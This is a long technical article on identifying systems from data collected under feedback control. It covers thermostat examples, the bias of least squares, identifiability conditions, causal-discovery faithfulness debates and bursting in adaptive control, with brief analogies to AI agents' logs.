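# System Identification When the System Chooses Its Own Actions

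## What it means to identify a system, and what changes when inputs are chosen in response to outputs

System identification means building a mathematical model of a system from records of its inputs and outputs. Engineers do this for furnaces, aircraft and chemical plants, whose behaviour they often cannot work out from physics alone. The standard methods assume that the inputs are unrelated to the unrecorded influences on the system. If the inputs are chosen in response to the outputs, this assumption fails, and a method that works well elsewhere can give an estimate that is far off or even has the wrong sign.

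In a heated room with a thermostat, the room is the system, the heat going in is the input, and the room's temperature is the output. Weather, open windows and the number of people in the room also affect the temperature. Nobody sets or records these, so they count together as the disturbance. The thermostat is the controller, which chooses the input. It turns the heater up when the room is cold, so the input depends on the output, and engineers call this a closed loop. If a timer replaced the thermostat, the heater would come on at set hours whatever the temperature, and the loop would be open.

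Two equations describe the room and the thermostat:

y = b·u + v

u = r − k·y

| Symbol | Meaning | In the room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y | output | temperature, in degrees above or below the target |
| u | action (the input) | heater power, in kilowatts above or below its usual setting |
| v | disturbance | how far weather, windows and people would push the temperature if the heater stayed at its usual setting |
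| r | outside signal, a variation added to the action independently of the disturbance | someone nudging the heater up or down on the toss of a coin |
| b | effect of the action on the output | degrees gained per extra kilowatt |
| k | strength of the feedback | extra kilowatts for each degree of cold |

Real rooms respond slowly and hold their heat, so engineering texts usually replace the single numbers b and k with filters, which are rules that combine present and past values. Enqvist's lecture course at Linköping University, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, sets up the same loop with filters. Splitting the action into a reaction and an outside signal is also common. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) divides the input into a feedback part, which can pick up noise from the process, and an injected part, which is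 independent of that noise. The analyst knows the injected part but measures only the total input.

### What least squares needs

Least squares is the usual way to estimate b from a record of u and y. It selects the slope β that makes the sum of squared misses, Σ(y − βu)², as small as possible. With u and y measured from their averages, that slope is Σuy / Σu². Putting b·u + v in place of y splits it in two:

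estimate = b + Σuv / Σu²

The estimate is the true effect plus an error that depends on whether the action and the disturbance moved together. Suppose a coin decides each day whether the heater runs 2 kilowatts above or below its usual setting. Cold weather then falls on high-heat days about as often as on low-heat days, so the products uv mostly cancel, though rarely exactly. If the disturbance typically moves the temperature by 4 degrees, the estimate typically misses b by about 0.2 degrees per kilowatt after 100 days, and by about 0.02 after 10,000. Statisticians measure this scatter by its variance, which shrinks with more data.

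Bias is error that more data does not remove. An open loop is no guarantee against it: a timer that always fires before dawn, when it is coldest outside, ties heat to cold weather much as a thermostat does. But with a thermostat the tie comes with the job. Solving the two equations for the action gives

u = (r − k·v) / (1 + b·k)

and the disturbance is part of the action unless k is zero. A thermostat that reacts a few minutes late has nearly the same problem, because weather that was cold a few minutes ago is usually still cold now.

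Enqvist gives an example with 10,000 samples from a closed loop, where the fitted model has the right form for the system but simplifies the disturbance. In an open loop, that simplification would not harm the estimate of the system, given enough data. In the closed loop, the estimate is biased, and the analyst cannot tell this from the size of the record. The size and direction of the bias depend on the balance between r and v in the action.

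### Three questions to put to one record

Take a room where each extra kilowatt really adds 2 degrees (b = 2), with a thermostat that adds 1.5 kilowatts for each degree of cold (k = 1.5) and no outside signal. Four days might look like this:

| Day | v (nobody records this) | u | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bitter | −8 | +3 | −2 |
| Cold | −4 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | +4 | −1.5 | +1 |

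The coefficient b measures the heater's effect on the room. Least squares on the last two columns estimates b as −2/3, which would mean that each extra kilowatt cools the room by two thirds of a degree. The true value is +2. The data lie exactly on the fitted line, so the usual measures of precision would indicate a perfect fit, and ten thousand more days of the same kind would give the same estimate.

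A person who only wants to forecast the house can use that −2/3 with confidence. If the heater is running 3 kilowatts above its usual setting, the room is 2 degrees too cold. The −2/3 describes the whole loop, including the weather and the thermostat. It fits every day in the table and will still fit next winter, as long as nobody changes the loop.

Identifying the thermostat's own rule is a separate problem. Comparing u with y shows that the thermostat adds 1.5 kilowatts for each degree of cold every day, which is k. The estimate is this clean only because nothing else influenced how the thermostat set the heater. An unrecorded outside signal would make the estimate of k less accurate too. For an AI agent, the equivalent of k is its policy, the possibly random rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed.

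Mixing up these questions can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a landlord plans to save fuel by capping the heater at 1 kilowatt above its usual setting, and uses the fitted line to estimate the effect. The predicted shortfall is two thirds of a degree. On the next bitter day the room is 6 degrees too cold, since 2 × 1 − 8 = −6, because the cap broke the link between weather and heat that the line had summarised. A record from a heater set by coin flips would have given the landlord the right value of b, but it would contain no information about how the thermostat behaves, because the thermostat was not setting the heat.

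A better thermostat makes the record even less useful to the landlord. With k at 20, the room is only 0.2 degrees too cold on the bitter day, while the heater runs 3.9 kilowatts above normal. The error of an ordinary thermometer hides variations that small, so heat seems to have no effect on temperature. The economist Nick Rowe used this case, under the name "Milton Friedman's thermostat", to explain a puzzle about central banks. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, a blog post that quotes Rowe's version, applies it to the US Federal Reserve. On that account, the Fed has adjusted the money supply since the mid-1980s to offset changes in output and in the speed at which money changes hands. The old correlation between money growth and inflation faded as a result, which is not evidence that money has stopped affecting prices.

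By 1941, economists had terms for the difference between forecasting a feedback loop and acting on it. That year, Jakob Marschak wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation asking for money to employ Trygve Haavelmo. In the note, he called predicting events that nobody controls "meteorological" and estimating what a given government policy would do "engineering", and warned that the two often require quite different coefficients. Bjerkholt (2010) reprints part of the note in *The “Meteorological” and the “Engineering” Type of Econometric Inference*.

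Haavelmo studied a case in which consumption depends on national income but is also part of it, so each affects the other. He showed that the average consumption observed at a given income does not follow the theoretical line relating the two. If a government held income at a chosen level by varying its own spending, the theoretical line would become the right one to use. A planner who sets income this way and a forecaster who only observes it would therefore need different slopes, even if they worked from the same statistics.

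### Why records so often come from closed loops

Experimenters often can't solve this problem by switching off the controller and running a clean experiment. Enqvist gives three reasons: the system is unstable without control, an experiment just for identification would cost too much, or the feedback is inherent in the system.

Instability is the strongest of these reasons. A balancing robot falls over in about a second without its controller, and a record of the fall contains little useful information. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026), which deals with neural networks trained and used inside control loops, starts from this situation. A baseline controller has to stay on during data collection to keep the machine stable. That controller reacts to a state that noise has already disturbed, so the inputs in the training data correlate with unmeasured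 noise. A network trained on such data can fit the correlation as if it were part of the machine.

Much industrial data is collected under feedback control because turning the controller off would be costly or unsafe. Disconnecting the regulators at a paper mill or refinery for a week could spoil the product or do worse damage. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, list safety, economics and instability as the cases where closed-loop identification matters most. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, wrote that most processes operate under some form of control, with inputs that depend partly on feedback, and that the feedback may be inherent in some systems, including economic and biological ones. For example, an experimenter can't disconnect buyers' responses to prices or the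 body's regulation of its own temperature.

An AI agent working through a task is like an economy or a body in that an experimenter cannot remove the feedback without changing the system being studied. A coding agent runs a program, gets an error message, and edits the code in response, so each command depends on earlier outputs. An agent that ignored its outputs would be a different agent, and probably a useless one. Data from an agent can also mislead in the same way as data from the thermostat. If an agent runs extra tests whenever the code looks fragile, its logs may show that heavier testing coincides with more bugs, and a reader who took that for the effect of testing would conclude that the agent should test less.

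### A short history

Haavelmo's best-known statement of the problem appeared in *Econometrica* in January 1943. It opens with two variables, each depending on the other plus its own random term. These are the thermostat's two equations with different letters. Haavelmo used them to show that least squares does not recover the effect of one variable on the other, and gave a way to recover such effects in special cases. Marschak wrote to him with questions that May, and according to Bjerkholt, their correspondence was probably the first discussion of the result at the Cowles Commission under Marschak. The Commission later built its research programme around models of this kind, which economists call simultaneous equations.

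Control engineers were working on their own version of this problem in the 1970s. By 1976 the literature was growing fast enough that a symposium in Tbilisi gave closed-loop identification a special session, and Gustavsson and colleagues wrote their survey for it. They attributed the confusion in the field to the failure of certain common methods on such data. Methods based on correlations can return the inverse of the feedback instead of the system. The −2/3 in the table above is an example, since it equals −1/k and does not depend on b. Gustavsson and colleagues were still fairly optimistic, because other methods give correct answers in a number of feedback cases, and the accuracy need not be worse than in an open loop. These results depend on certain conditions, above all that the system is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the kind being collected would single out one answer.

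Engineers are still working on those conditions. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods working directly from inputs and outputs can need a correct model of the noise to avoid bias from the feedback. Such a model is hard to get because the noise is not measured.

In medicine, the problem arose in the study of factory workers' health. James Robins, a physician who had trained in internal medicine and helped found an occupational health clinic at Yale, began working on it in 1982. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces his interest to two sources. One was a paper on the healthy worker survivor effect, the tendency of people in poor health to leave work while the healthy stay on and accumulate exposure. The other was his own experience of adjusting patients'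 treatments as their condition changed. A doctor who does this is a controller in the sense used here, with the treatment as the action and the patient's condition as the output.

In studies of workplace exposure, a worker's failing health can be a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome, because it affects whether exposure continues and also predicts death. But earlier exposure may have damaged the worker's health. Robins (1986), in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, showed that standard analyses may then understate the harm whether or not they adjust for health. Robins used a new method to reanalyse deaths in a group of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, and found that arsenic had raised mortality, both overall and from lung cancer. Standard methods had failed to detect any harm.

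## How feedback biases an estimate

The slope estimated from the four-day table had the wrong sign because the heater responded only to the weather. In most records it also responds to an outside signal, and a short formula gives the estimated slope for any mix of the two.

### The smallest case

The loop's two equations gave u = (r − k·v) / (1 + b·k) for the action. For the output they give

y = (b·r + v) / (1 + b·k)

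The least-squares slope of y on u is their covariance (the average product of their departures from their means) divided by the variance of u. Because r and v are independent, products of one with the other average out to zero over a long record. The factor 1 + b·k cancels, and the slope tends to

(b·var r − k·var v) / (var r + k²·var v)

Suppose each kilowatt adds one degree (b = 1), the thermostat adds 2 kilowatts for each degree of cold (k = 2), and the disturbance has variance 1. The outside signal can be absent, weak or strong:

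| Variance of r | Share of the action's variance due to r | Slope (true value: 1) | Share of the variation in y that the fitted line accounts for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | −0.5 | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | −0.2 | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 10% |
| 100 | 96% | 0.94 | 91% |

The estimate has the wrong sign until the variance of r exceeds 2. When the outside signal supplies half of the action's variance, the estimate is still only a quarter of the true effect. As in the four-day table, the worst estimate fits the data perfectly.

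Writing w for the share of the action's variance due to r, the same formula becomes

slope = w·b + (1 − w)·(−1/k)

The estimate is a weighted average of b, a property of the room, and −1/k, a property of the thermostat. With no outside signal, the estimate is just −1/k. Even if someone unplugged the heater and logged only the thermostat's commands, the slope would still be −0.5.

### One estimate for each frequency

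A room responds differently to slow and fast changes in heat, so engineers often want more than one number. Spectral analysis splits the record into slow and fast oscillations and estimates a separate effect at each frequency. Let G be the room's response at some frequency and F the thermostat's. Both are complex numbers, which carry a time shift as well as a size. Let Φr and Φv be the variance of r and v at that frequency. The estimate then tends to

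(G·Φr − F*·Φv) / (Φr + |F|²·Φv)

where F* is the complex conjugate of F. This is the earlier formula with G in place of b and F in place of k, and without an outside signal it reduces to −1/F. Enqvist's slide prints a minus sign in the denominator. That must be a slip, because the same lecture writes the input's spectrum as the sum of a part from the outside signal and a part from the disturbance.

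The bias can be small at one frequency and severe at another. Suppose someone nudges the heater up for ten minutes and down for the next ten, all winter. The nudges nearly cancel over a day, so the outside signal has plenty of variance at high frequencies and almost none at the daily frequency. The estimate would be about right for quick changes in heat but close to −1/F for the daily cycle, which is probably what the landlord cares about. A more elaborate model of the room would not help, because spectral analysis already assumes no particular form for the system. Enqvist's spectral estimate also misses the true response on the 10,000 closed-loop samples described earlier.

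### The direct method

The direct method uses only u and y and ignores the feedback. It fits a model of the system and a model of the disturbance together, choosing both to keep one-step-ahead forecast errors small. The disturbance model passes white noise, a stream of unpredictable shocks, through a filter H so that their effects last. A cold front, for example, arrives as a shock and then stays for days.

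Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, studied how the correlation between input and noise can bias this method, and how the choice of noise model can prevent it. Enqvist gives a formula for the size of the bias B at each frequency, for the case where the two models share no parameters:

|B|² = (λ / Φu) · (Φuv / Φu) · |H − Ĥ|²

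| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| λ | variance of the shocks |
| Φu | variance of the action at this frequency |
| Φuv | the part of Φu that comes from the disturbance by way of the feedback |
| H, Ĥ | the true noise filter and the fitted one |

The bias therefore grows with the noise relative to the input, the share of the input due to feedback, and the error in the noise model. Because these factors multiply, the bias is small if any one of them is near zero. In an open loop, none of the input comes from feedback, so a crude noise model does not bias the estimate.

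Suppose the shocks' variance is a quarter of the action's variance, feedback supplies half of the action's variance, and the noise filter is off by 1. Then |B| is about 0.35. Adding enough outside signal to raise the action's variance tenfold makes both fractions ten times smaller, so |B| drops to about 0.035 even though the noise filter's error is unchanged.

### When feedback causes no bias

An error-free noise model removes the bias in that formula, but only if the loop contains a delay. The two-equation model of the room has no delay. Today's weather changes today's temperature, which changes today's heat, so u and v are correlated within the same day. Enqvist's setup prevents this by requiring a delay in either the controller or the system.

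With a delay, the nature of the disturbance starts to matter. Let the thermostat respond to the previous reading, so that u(t) = −k·y(t−1), with no outside signal. If the disturbance is white noise, today's v is a fresh shock that the thermostat could not have reacted to, and plain least squares gives b. If the disturbance lingers, yesterday's reading carries information about today's weather, and the bias returns. Suppose a fraction a of each day's disturbance carries over to the next, with a new shock on top. The slope then tends to

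(b·k − a) / (k·(1 − a·b·k))

Take b = 1 and k = 0.5. (With a one-step delay and b = 1, a k of 1 or more would make the temperature swing ever more widely.)

| Fraction of the disturbance that carries over (a) | Slope (true value: 1) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.45 |

As a approaches 1 the slope approaches −2, which is −1/k again.

An analyst who knows that a is 0.9 can correct for this by subtracting 0.9 times yesterday's values from today's in both columns. This leaves only the fresh shock from the disturbance, which is unrelated to any heat the thermostat has chosen so far, and the estimated slope is 1. The direct method does much the same while also estimating a. According to Enqvist, it requires an informative record, for instance one in which the outside signal varies enough, and a model that can describe both the true system and the true disturbance.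 On the 10,000 samples, a model that met both conditions recovered the system accurately.

Averaging the records can hide the delay between a change and the controller's reaction to it. If a thermostat reacts to the weather within minutes, a minute-by-minute log shows the delay, but a log of daily averages puts the weather and the reaction in the same entry.

### When the correlation vanishes

Feedback can also hide an effect completely, as in Friedman's thermostat. In Rowe's version, a house's oil use has a strong negative correlation with outdoor temperature and none with indoor temperature. One econometrician concludes that burning oil cools the weather, and another that warm weather reduces oil use. Both believe that burning oil has no effect on indoor temperature, so they turn off the furnace to save money. Testing and bugs would look similarly unrelated in the log of a coding agent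 that always tested just enough to keep its bug rate steady.

In the two-equation thermostat, though, u is exactly −k·y when there is no outside signal, so heat and temperature have a correlation of −1 however strong the feedback is. The correlation fades only if something else is added, such as thermometer error. Suppose b = 2, the weather typically moves the room's temperature by 4 degrees, and the analyst uses a separate thermometer that is typically off by half a degree. The correlation between heat and measured temperature is then −0.89 with k at 1.5, −0.19 with k at 20, and −0.02 with k at 200.

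With integral control, the correlation vanishes even if every instrument is perfect. A proportional controller like the one in the two equations sets the heat according to how cold the room is now. An integral controller keeps turning the heat up while the room is too cold and down while it is too warm.

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated an integral controller. The output was the action plus the disturbance, the target was fixed, and the action changed at 100 times the current error per second. The disturbance wandered smoothly and much more slowly than the controller could respond. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations came out as follows:

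| Pair | Causal connection | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action and output | direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and output | direct | 0.043 |
| Action and disturbance | only by way of the output | −0.999 |

In runs like these, correlations smaller than about 0.05 could be chance, so the pairs with a direct causal link show no detectable correlation. The pair without a direct link is almost perfectly correlated.

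When the target is zero, the controller's rule is du/dt = −k·y, so the output y is proportional to the rate at which the action u changes. Kennaway proves that a quantity with a stable long-run average has no correlation with its own rate of change, provided the correlation exists. The action and output are therefore uncorrelated. Their covariance depends on the integral of u·(du/dt), which equals the change in u²/2 between the start and end of the record. If u ends where it began, that change is zero. Otherwise, its contribution to the covariance becomes negligible as the record grows. Similarly, someone who gets neither richer nor poorer over the years will show no correlation between average monthly balance and net monthly income.

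An integral controller has the heat on high because the room has been cold. While the heat is high, the room is slightly too warm about as often as it is slightly too cold. Under proportional control, the heat is high only when the room is currently cold, so the two columns are perfectly correlated and the slope is −1/k.

In Kennaway's run with a proportional controller, the action and the error (the gap between target and output) moved in lockstep, with a correlation of 1.000. The action's correlation with the output was −0.041, because the target moved and the output followed it. With a fixed target, that correlation would have been −1. (The text calls the target constant, but the results include correlations for it, which a constant would not have.) The action also set how fast the output changed rather than its level, so holding the output at a new level required no lasting change in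 the action.

Moving the integral controller's target raised the correlation between action and output to 0.718. The moving target acts as an outside signal, and in this run it supplied about half of the action's variance. That is still too little for a correct estimate, and the least-squares slope is about half the true effect.

Measuring most of the disturbance may not be enough to correct for it. In another of Kennaway's runs, the analyst could measure influences that made up 90% of the disturbance's variance. The output exactly equals the action plus the full disturbance, but the action plus the measured part had a correlation of only 0.132 with the output. This was because the unmeasured part was still much larger than the small variations in the output that the controller had let through.

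Experiments on a running loop can mislead too. In Kennaway's example, placing a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. An experimenter who sees the furnace slow down might look for a candle detector. Forcing the room to a chosen temperature is not much better, because the experimenter either overpowers the thermostat and studies a room in an abnormal state, or adds another disturbance for the thermostat to cancel. The psychologist William Powers had earlier made a related point about experiments on behaviour.

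### Faithfulness

These zeros are a serious problem for causal discovery, a family of methods for inferring from data which variables cause which and drawing the result as a diagram. The methods usually rely on two assumptions. The causal Markov condition implies that variables with no causal connection, either direct or through a common cause, are statistically independent. Faithfulness is roughly the converse assumption, that the only independences in the data, with or without other variables held fixed, are those the Markov condition implies for the true diagram. Kennaway sums up faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". Even without a controller, sampling error can make the independences found in the data differ from those the diagram implies. *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) studies how several such failures can occur together.

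Everyone in this debate agrees that faithfulness can fail by coincidence. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) gives the example of exercise, which burns calories but also makes a person eat more, so the two effects could cancel exactly. Similarly, in the two-equation room with b = 1, k = 2 and a disturbance of variance 1, the slope is zero only when the variance of r is exactly 2. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, who helped found the field, argued that such cases can be ignored because exact cancellations make up a vanishingly small part of all possible parameter values (a set of measure zero).

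Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, answers that nature does not draw parameter values at random. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people encounter them all the time. Some sea slugs, for example, live in estuaries where salinity changes with the tides. They keep their internal salt level nearly constant, partly with two ion pumps that work together. Slugs with badly matched pumps died, so the survivors have the balance that would be extremely improbable under the measure-zero argument. Andersen adds that near-cancellations cause the same problem, because a researcher who does not yet have the right diagram cannot tell them from exact ones.

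Kennaway's objection is stronger because the integral controller produces a zero correlation without needing its settings to balance. The correlation stays at zero even if the settings change a little or more data is collected. On this view, no method that requires faithfulness can work on such systems, which are common in living things and machines.

It is less clear whether an analyst could detect the failure from the data. Kennaway writes that the data from each simulated system are faithful to some diagram, but never to the true one. For the integral controller with a fixed target, that holds if nobody records the disturbance, because the analyst then has two uncorrelated variables, and a diagram with no arrows fits them. If someone records the disturbance exactly, the analyst can detect the failure. Action and output are then uncorrelated overall but perfectly correlated once the disturbance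 is held fixed, and no diagram without loops is faithful to that pattern. The run with 90% of the disturbance measured suggests that this sign of failure is faint in practice.

Weinberger accepts that control systems violate faithfulness, that the violations are widespread, and that the measure-zero argument does not cover them, but denies that they threaten causal inference. The main example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning balls that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. When a brief extra load slows the engine, the governor lets in more steam and the speed recovers. A chain of causes runs from the load to the engine's speed a hundred moments later, yet the two are uncorrelated. Weinberger argues that the brief load is not a cause of the speed on that longer time scale. In this account, one model describes the engine while it recovers and another once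 it has settled, and problems arise only when someone applies the short-term model to the long term. Weinberger welcomes the fact that disturbances fade, because people could hardly make causal claims about complicated systems if every small disturbance had a lasting effect.

This works better for disturbances than for the action. A landlord who asks whether one cold night will affect March's average temperature can safely answer no, as long as the thermostat stays on. A landlord who wants to cap the heater needs b, and the heater warms the room on every time scale over which the thermostat uses it. A shorter time scale may not reveal the heater's effect either. When Kennaway made the disturbances vary ten times faster than the controller could respond, the action and the output were still uncorrelated, because the action was building up from past errors.

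*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) applies the same criticism to systems that have no controller. In many nonlinear systems, an effect changes sign with the state of the system. In the paper's toy example, more predators mean slower prey growth in one ecological phase and faster growth in the other. If the system spends equal time in both phases, the overall correlation is close to zero even though predators affect prey throughout. The balance need not be exact, because the correlation only has to fall below what the sample can detect, which is about 0.02 with 10,000 independent records. But if two phases with equally strong, opposite effects split the time 60 to 40, a fifth of the effect remains after averaging, and a large sample would often reveal it. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how many real systems are balanced closely enough to hide an effect.

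Adding time lags to the diagram helps when effects arrive late, but not when the analyst is averaging over a hidden state. *When Dependence Disappears* finds more promise in convergent cross mapping, which does not rely on overall correlation. It reconstructs the system's path twice, using lagged values of a different variable each time, and checks whether moments close together on the first path are also close together on the second. Critics have found that it can fail when the record is short or noisy, or when the variables move in step or share a periodic driver. The daily weather cycle is such a driver in a heated house.

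## When the data cannot tell two models apart

The direct method needs informative data as well as a good model of the disturbance. Without informative data, it can fail even if nothing biases the estimate, because a range of very different systems fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind will not narrow that range.

Take a machine that a motor keeps upright, such as a robot on two wheels:

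y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t)

The output y is the tilt, the action u is the motor's push, and e is a fresh random shock at each step. The number a is the fraction of a tilt that remains after one step if the motor does nothing. If a is below 1, tilts die away. If it is above 1, they grow and the machine falls over. As before, b is the effect of the action. The controller pushes against the tilt, with u(t) = −k·y(t), so

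y(t) = (a − b·k)·y(t−1) + e(t)

A long record gives the right value for a − bk, the fraction of each tilt that carries over to the next step. It contains no other information about a or b. Here are two machines under three settings of the controller:

| Setting of the controller | Carry-over if a = 0.9, b = 0.5 | Carry-over if a = 1.3, b = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| k = 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
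| k = 0 (motor off) | 0.9 | 1.3 |

With k at 0.8, the two models fit the record equally well and make the same forecasts. Suppose an engineer lowers k to 0.2 to save the battery. If the first model is right, the machine wobbles for longer after each shock, but if the second is right, each tilt is 10% larger than the one before and the machine falls over.

Knowing the controller's setting doesn't help tell the two models apart, as Gustavsson and colleagues pointed out for this same case. The rule makes u + 0.8y equal to zero at every step, so an analyst can add any multiple of u(t−1) + 0.8·y(t−1) to the right-hand side of the machine's equation without changing any predictions. Adding half of it turns the first model into the second. An analyst who already knows one of the two parameters can work out the other from the data. If a is 0.9, for example, then b has to be 0.5.

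Software may return an answer even when many pairs fit equally well. Some least-squares programs choose the pair closest to zero, here a = 0.30 and b = −0.24, which implies that the motor pushes the wrong way. Bayesian methods have a similar weakness, because their results depend on the analyst's starting assumptions wherever the data leave the answer open. In *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Narayan, Jakobsen and Uhlen (2026) develop a Bayesian method for power grids, where several correlated inputs affect one output. They note that an estimator can split the output neatly between its sources, but that this doesn't establish that the split is identifiable.

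### Persistent excitation

In *Informative data*, Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković divide identifiability into a condition on the model and a condition on the record. The model must not have two parameter settings that always make the same predictions. The record must be informative, which means that any two models whose predictions on it have a mean squared difference of zero are the same model. The machine's equation meets the condition on the model, but its record at k = 0.8 is not informative.

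Engineers state the second condition as persistent excitation. Let φ(t) be the list of numbers that the model multiplies by its parameters, here y(t−1) and u(t−1). The list is persistently exciting if the long-run average of the matrix φφᵀ is positive definite. This means that every weighted sum of the entries has a mean square above zero, unless all the weights are zero. The machine's record fails this condition because 0.8·y + u is always zero.

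For a single signal u, the list is u(t−1), u(t−2), …, u(t−n), and the signal is persistently exciting of order n if that list passes the test. Equivalently, the signal has power at n or more frequencies, counting positive and negative frequencies separately. A nonzero constant has order 1 and a sine wave has order 2. A signal set by a new coin toss at every step passes the test for every n.

In an open loop, identifying a and b in the machine's equation requires an action that is persistently exciting of order 1 only. In the closed loop, the shocks shake the motor at every frequency, so the action is persistently exciting of every order, yet a and b are still not identifiable. They can be identified only if the action varies in some way that the recorded outputs do not account for.

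### What restores identifiability

Running the machine at both settings of k would determine a and b. Suppose the carry-over is 0.5 when k is 0.8, and 0.8 when k is 0.2. Then a − 0.8b = 0.5 and a − 0.2b = 0.8. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.6b = 0.3, so b is 0.5 and a is 0.9. If the second carry-over were 1.1 instead, b would be 1 and a would be 1.3, but the engineer would have to end that trial quickly because a carry-over above 1 makes the state grow at every step.

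The settings need to be far apart. With 1,000 steps at each of these two settings, the estimate of b is typically off by about 0.06 if the first model is right. With settings of 0.8 and 0.74, it is typically off by about 0.64, which is more than b itself.

Gustavsson and colleagues show that two different controllers are enough to identify any linear system with one input and one output. Without outside signals, the number needed is at least one plus the ratio of inputs to outputs, so a building with three heaters and one thermometer needs at least four. *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems* proves that switching among enough fixed controllers restores identifiability in all but exceptional cases, and gives an upper limit on the number needed.

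An outside signal makes switching unnecessary. If u = −0.8y + r, then u + 0.8y equals r instead of zero, and least squares can separate a from b. According to Gustavsson and colleagues, this works whatever the feedback is, provided that there is one independent outside signal for each input, that the signals are persistently exciting of every order, and that the loop contains a delay. (A later section deals with how to add such a signal safely.)

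Sometimes the loop already contains a suitable signal. Anderson and Gevers (1982), in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, consider loops where nobody can inject a test signal and the feedback rule is unknown, for example because a person is at the controls. A person's reactions are never perfectly regular. If the irregular part is unrelated to the disturbance, it serves the same purpose as r, and the analyst can recover the system from the recorded actions and outputs.

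A more complicated controller can also be enough. Suppose the motor reacts to the previous tilt as well as the current one, with u(t) = −0.6·y(t) − 0.2·y(t−1). Then

y(t) = (a − 0.6b)·y(t−1) − 0.2b·y(t−2) + e(t)

The coefficient on the older tilt gives b, and the other coefficient then gives a. A longer delay between push and tilt separates a and b in much the same way. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives the exact conditions under which a fixed, noise-free controller is sufficient without any outside signal.

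Gevers and colleagues show how much outside signal is needed when the controller is too simple. Suppose the system's equation uses p past outputs and q past actions, and the controller combines the current output with m earlier outputs and n of its own earlier actions. If the shocks are fresh at each step, the record is informative without an outside signal if and only if m is at least p or n is at least q. Otherwise, the outside signal needs an order equal to the smaller of p − m and q − n.

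For the original machine that number is 1, so a constant is enough in theory, and the engineer could aim for a steady tilt other than zero. In practice this is fragile, because a steady wind that the model leaves out would look the same as an effect of the constant.

Relying on a complicated controller is fragile too, because it assumes the analyst knows how complicated the system is. If the machine's tilt also depended directly on the tilt two steps earlier, that effect would merge with −0.2b and the ambiguity would return. With fixed, noise-free feedback and no outside signal, the analyst cannot check that assumption afterwards from the record. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that a whole family of more complicated systems would have produced exactly the same record.

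Shardt and Huang report in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification* that routine factory data, collected without varying the target, had in practice proved usable only where time delays were long or sampling was fast.

### How good control leads to bursts

A controller is designed to keep the output steady, which removes much of the information in the record. If the shocks stopped, a well-controlled machine would come to rest with every y and u at zero, and further recording would add no information.

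This is a serious problem for adaptive control, in which the controller keeps re-estimating the system and adjusting itself to the latest estimate. An adaptive controller can run smoothly for a long time, suddenly swing out of control, and then recover, which engineers call bursting. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), by Brian Anderson, showed that several widely used estimation methods are prone to it.

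Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very small example. In the symbols used above, with b known to be 1, the system is

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + c

where c is a constant push that the designer does not know about. The controller keeps an estimate â of a, and sets u(t) = 1 − â·y(t) to bring the output to a target of 1. After each step it moves â slightly, in whichever direction would have reduced the last forecast error.

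Let a be 1.5 and c be 0.9. The loop settles with the output on target and â at 2.4. Every forecast is now correct, even though the estimate is off by 0.9. With the output constant at 1, a constant push of 0.9 has the same effect as an extra 0.9 in a, so â includes the push.

For a fixed estimate, the loop multiplies any deviation by a − â. This factor is −0.9 here, so each deviation is slightly smaller than the last and has the opposite sign. If c is 1.1 instead, â drifts towards 2.6 and the factor approaches −1.1, which makes deviations grow at every step. While the swings are small, they do not correct the estimate and can make it worse. Once they are large enough to take the output far from 1, they correct the estimate, because a constant push and a larger a have very different effects there. The estimate drops back towards 1.5, the output settles, and the drift begins again.

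Better estimation methods do not remove the problem. In *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, Tsakalis (1997) proves that in a wide class of methods, arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts if nothing guarantees excitation. The worst-case size of these bursts depends on the size of the inputs and on the range of parameter values that the designer considers possible, and it does not shrink with the disturbance.

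To see the idea behind the proof, suppose y = u + v, where u is the action and v is the disturbance. The true effect of the action is then 1, and the designer allows for any effect from −5 to 5. While the actions are no larger than 0.01, a disturbance of −6u is no larger than 0.06. The data then fit an effect of −5 exactly, so the estimate moves to −5. The next action of size 1 produces an error of about 6.

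A disturbance normally follows the action this exactly when a closed loop has no outside signal, as in the thermostat's record.

Tsakalis also considers systems that change slowly. During a quiet spell, the true parameters can change without affecting the forecast errors, and this shows only when the inputs pick up again. A common safeguard, which stops the estimate from reacting to small errors, cannot rule out bursts in this case.

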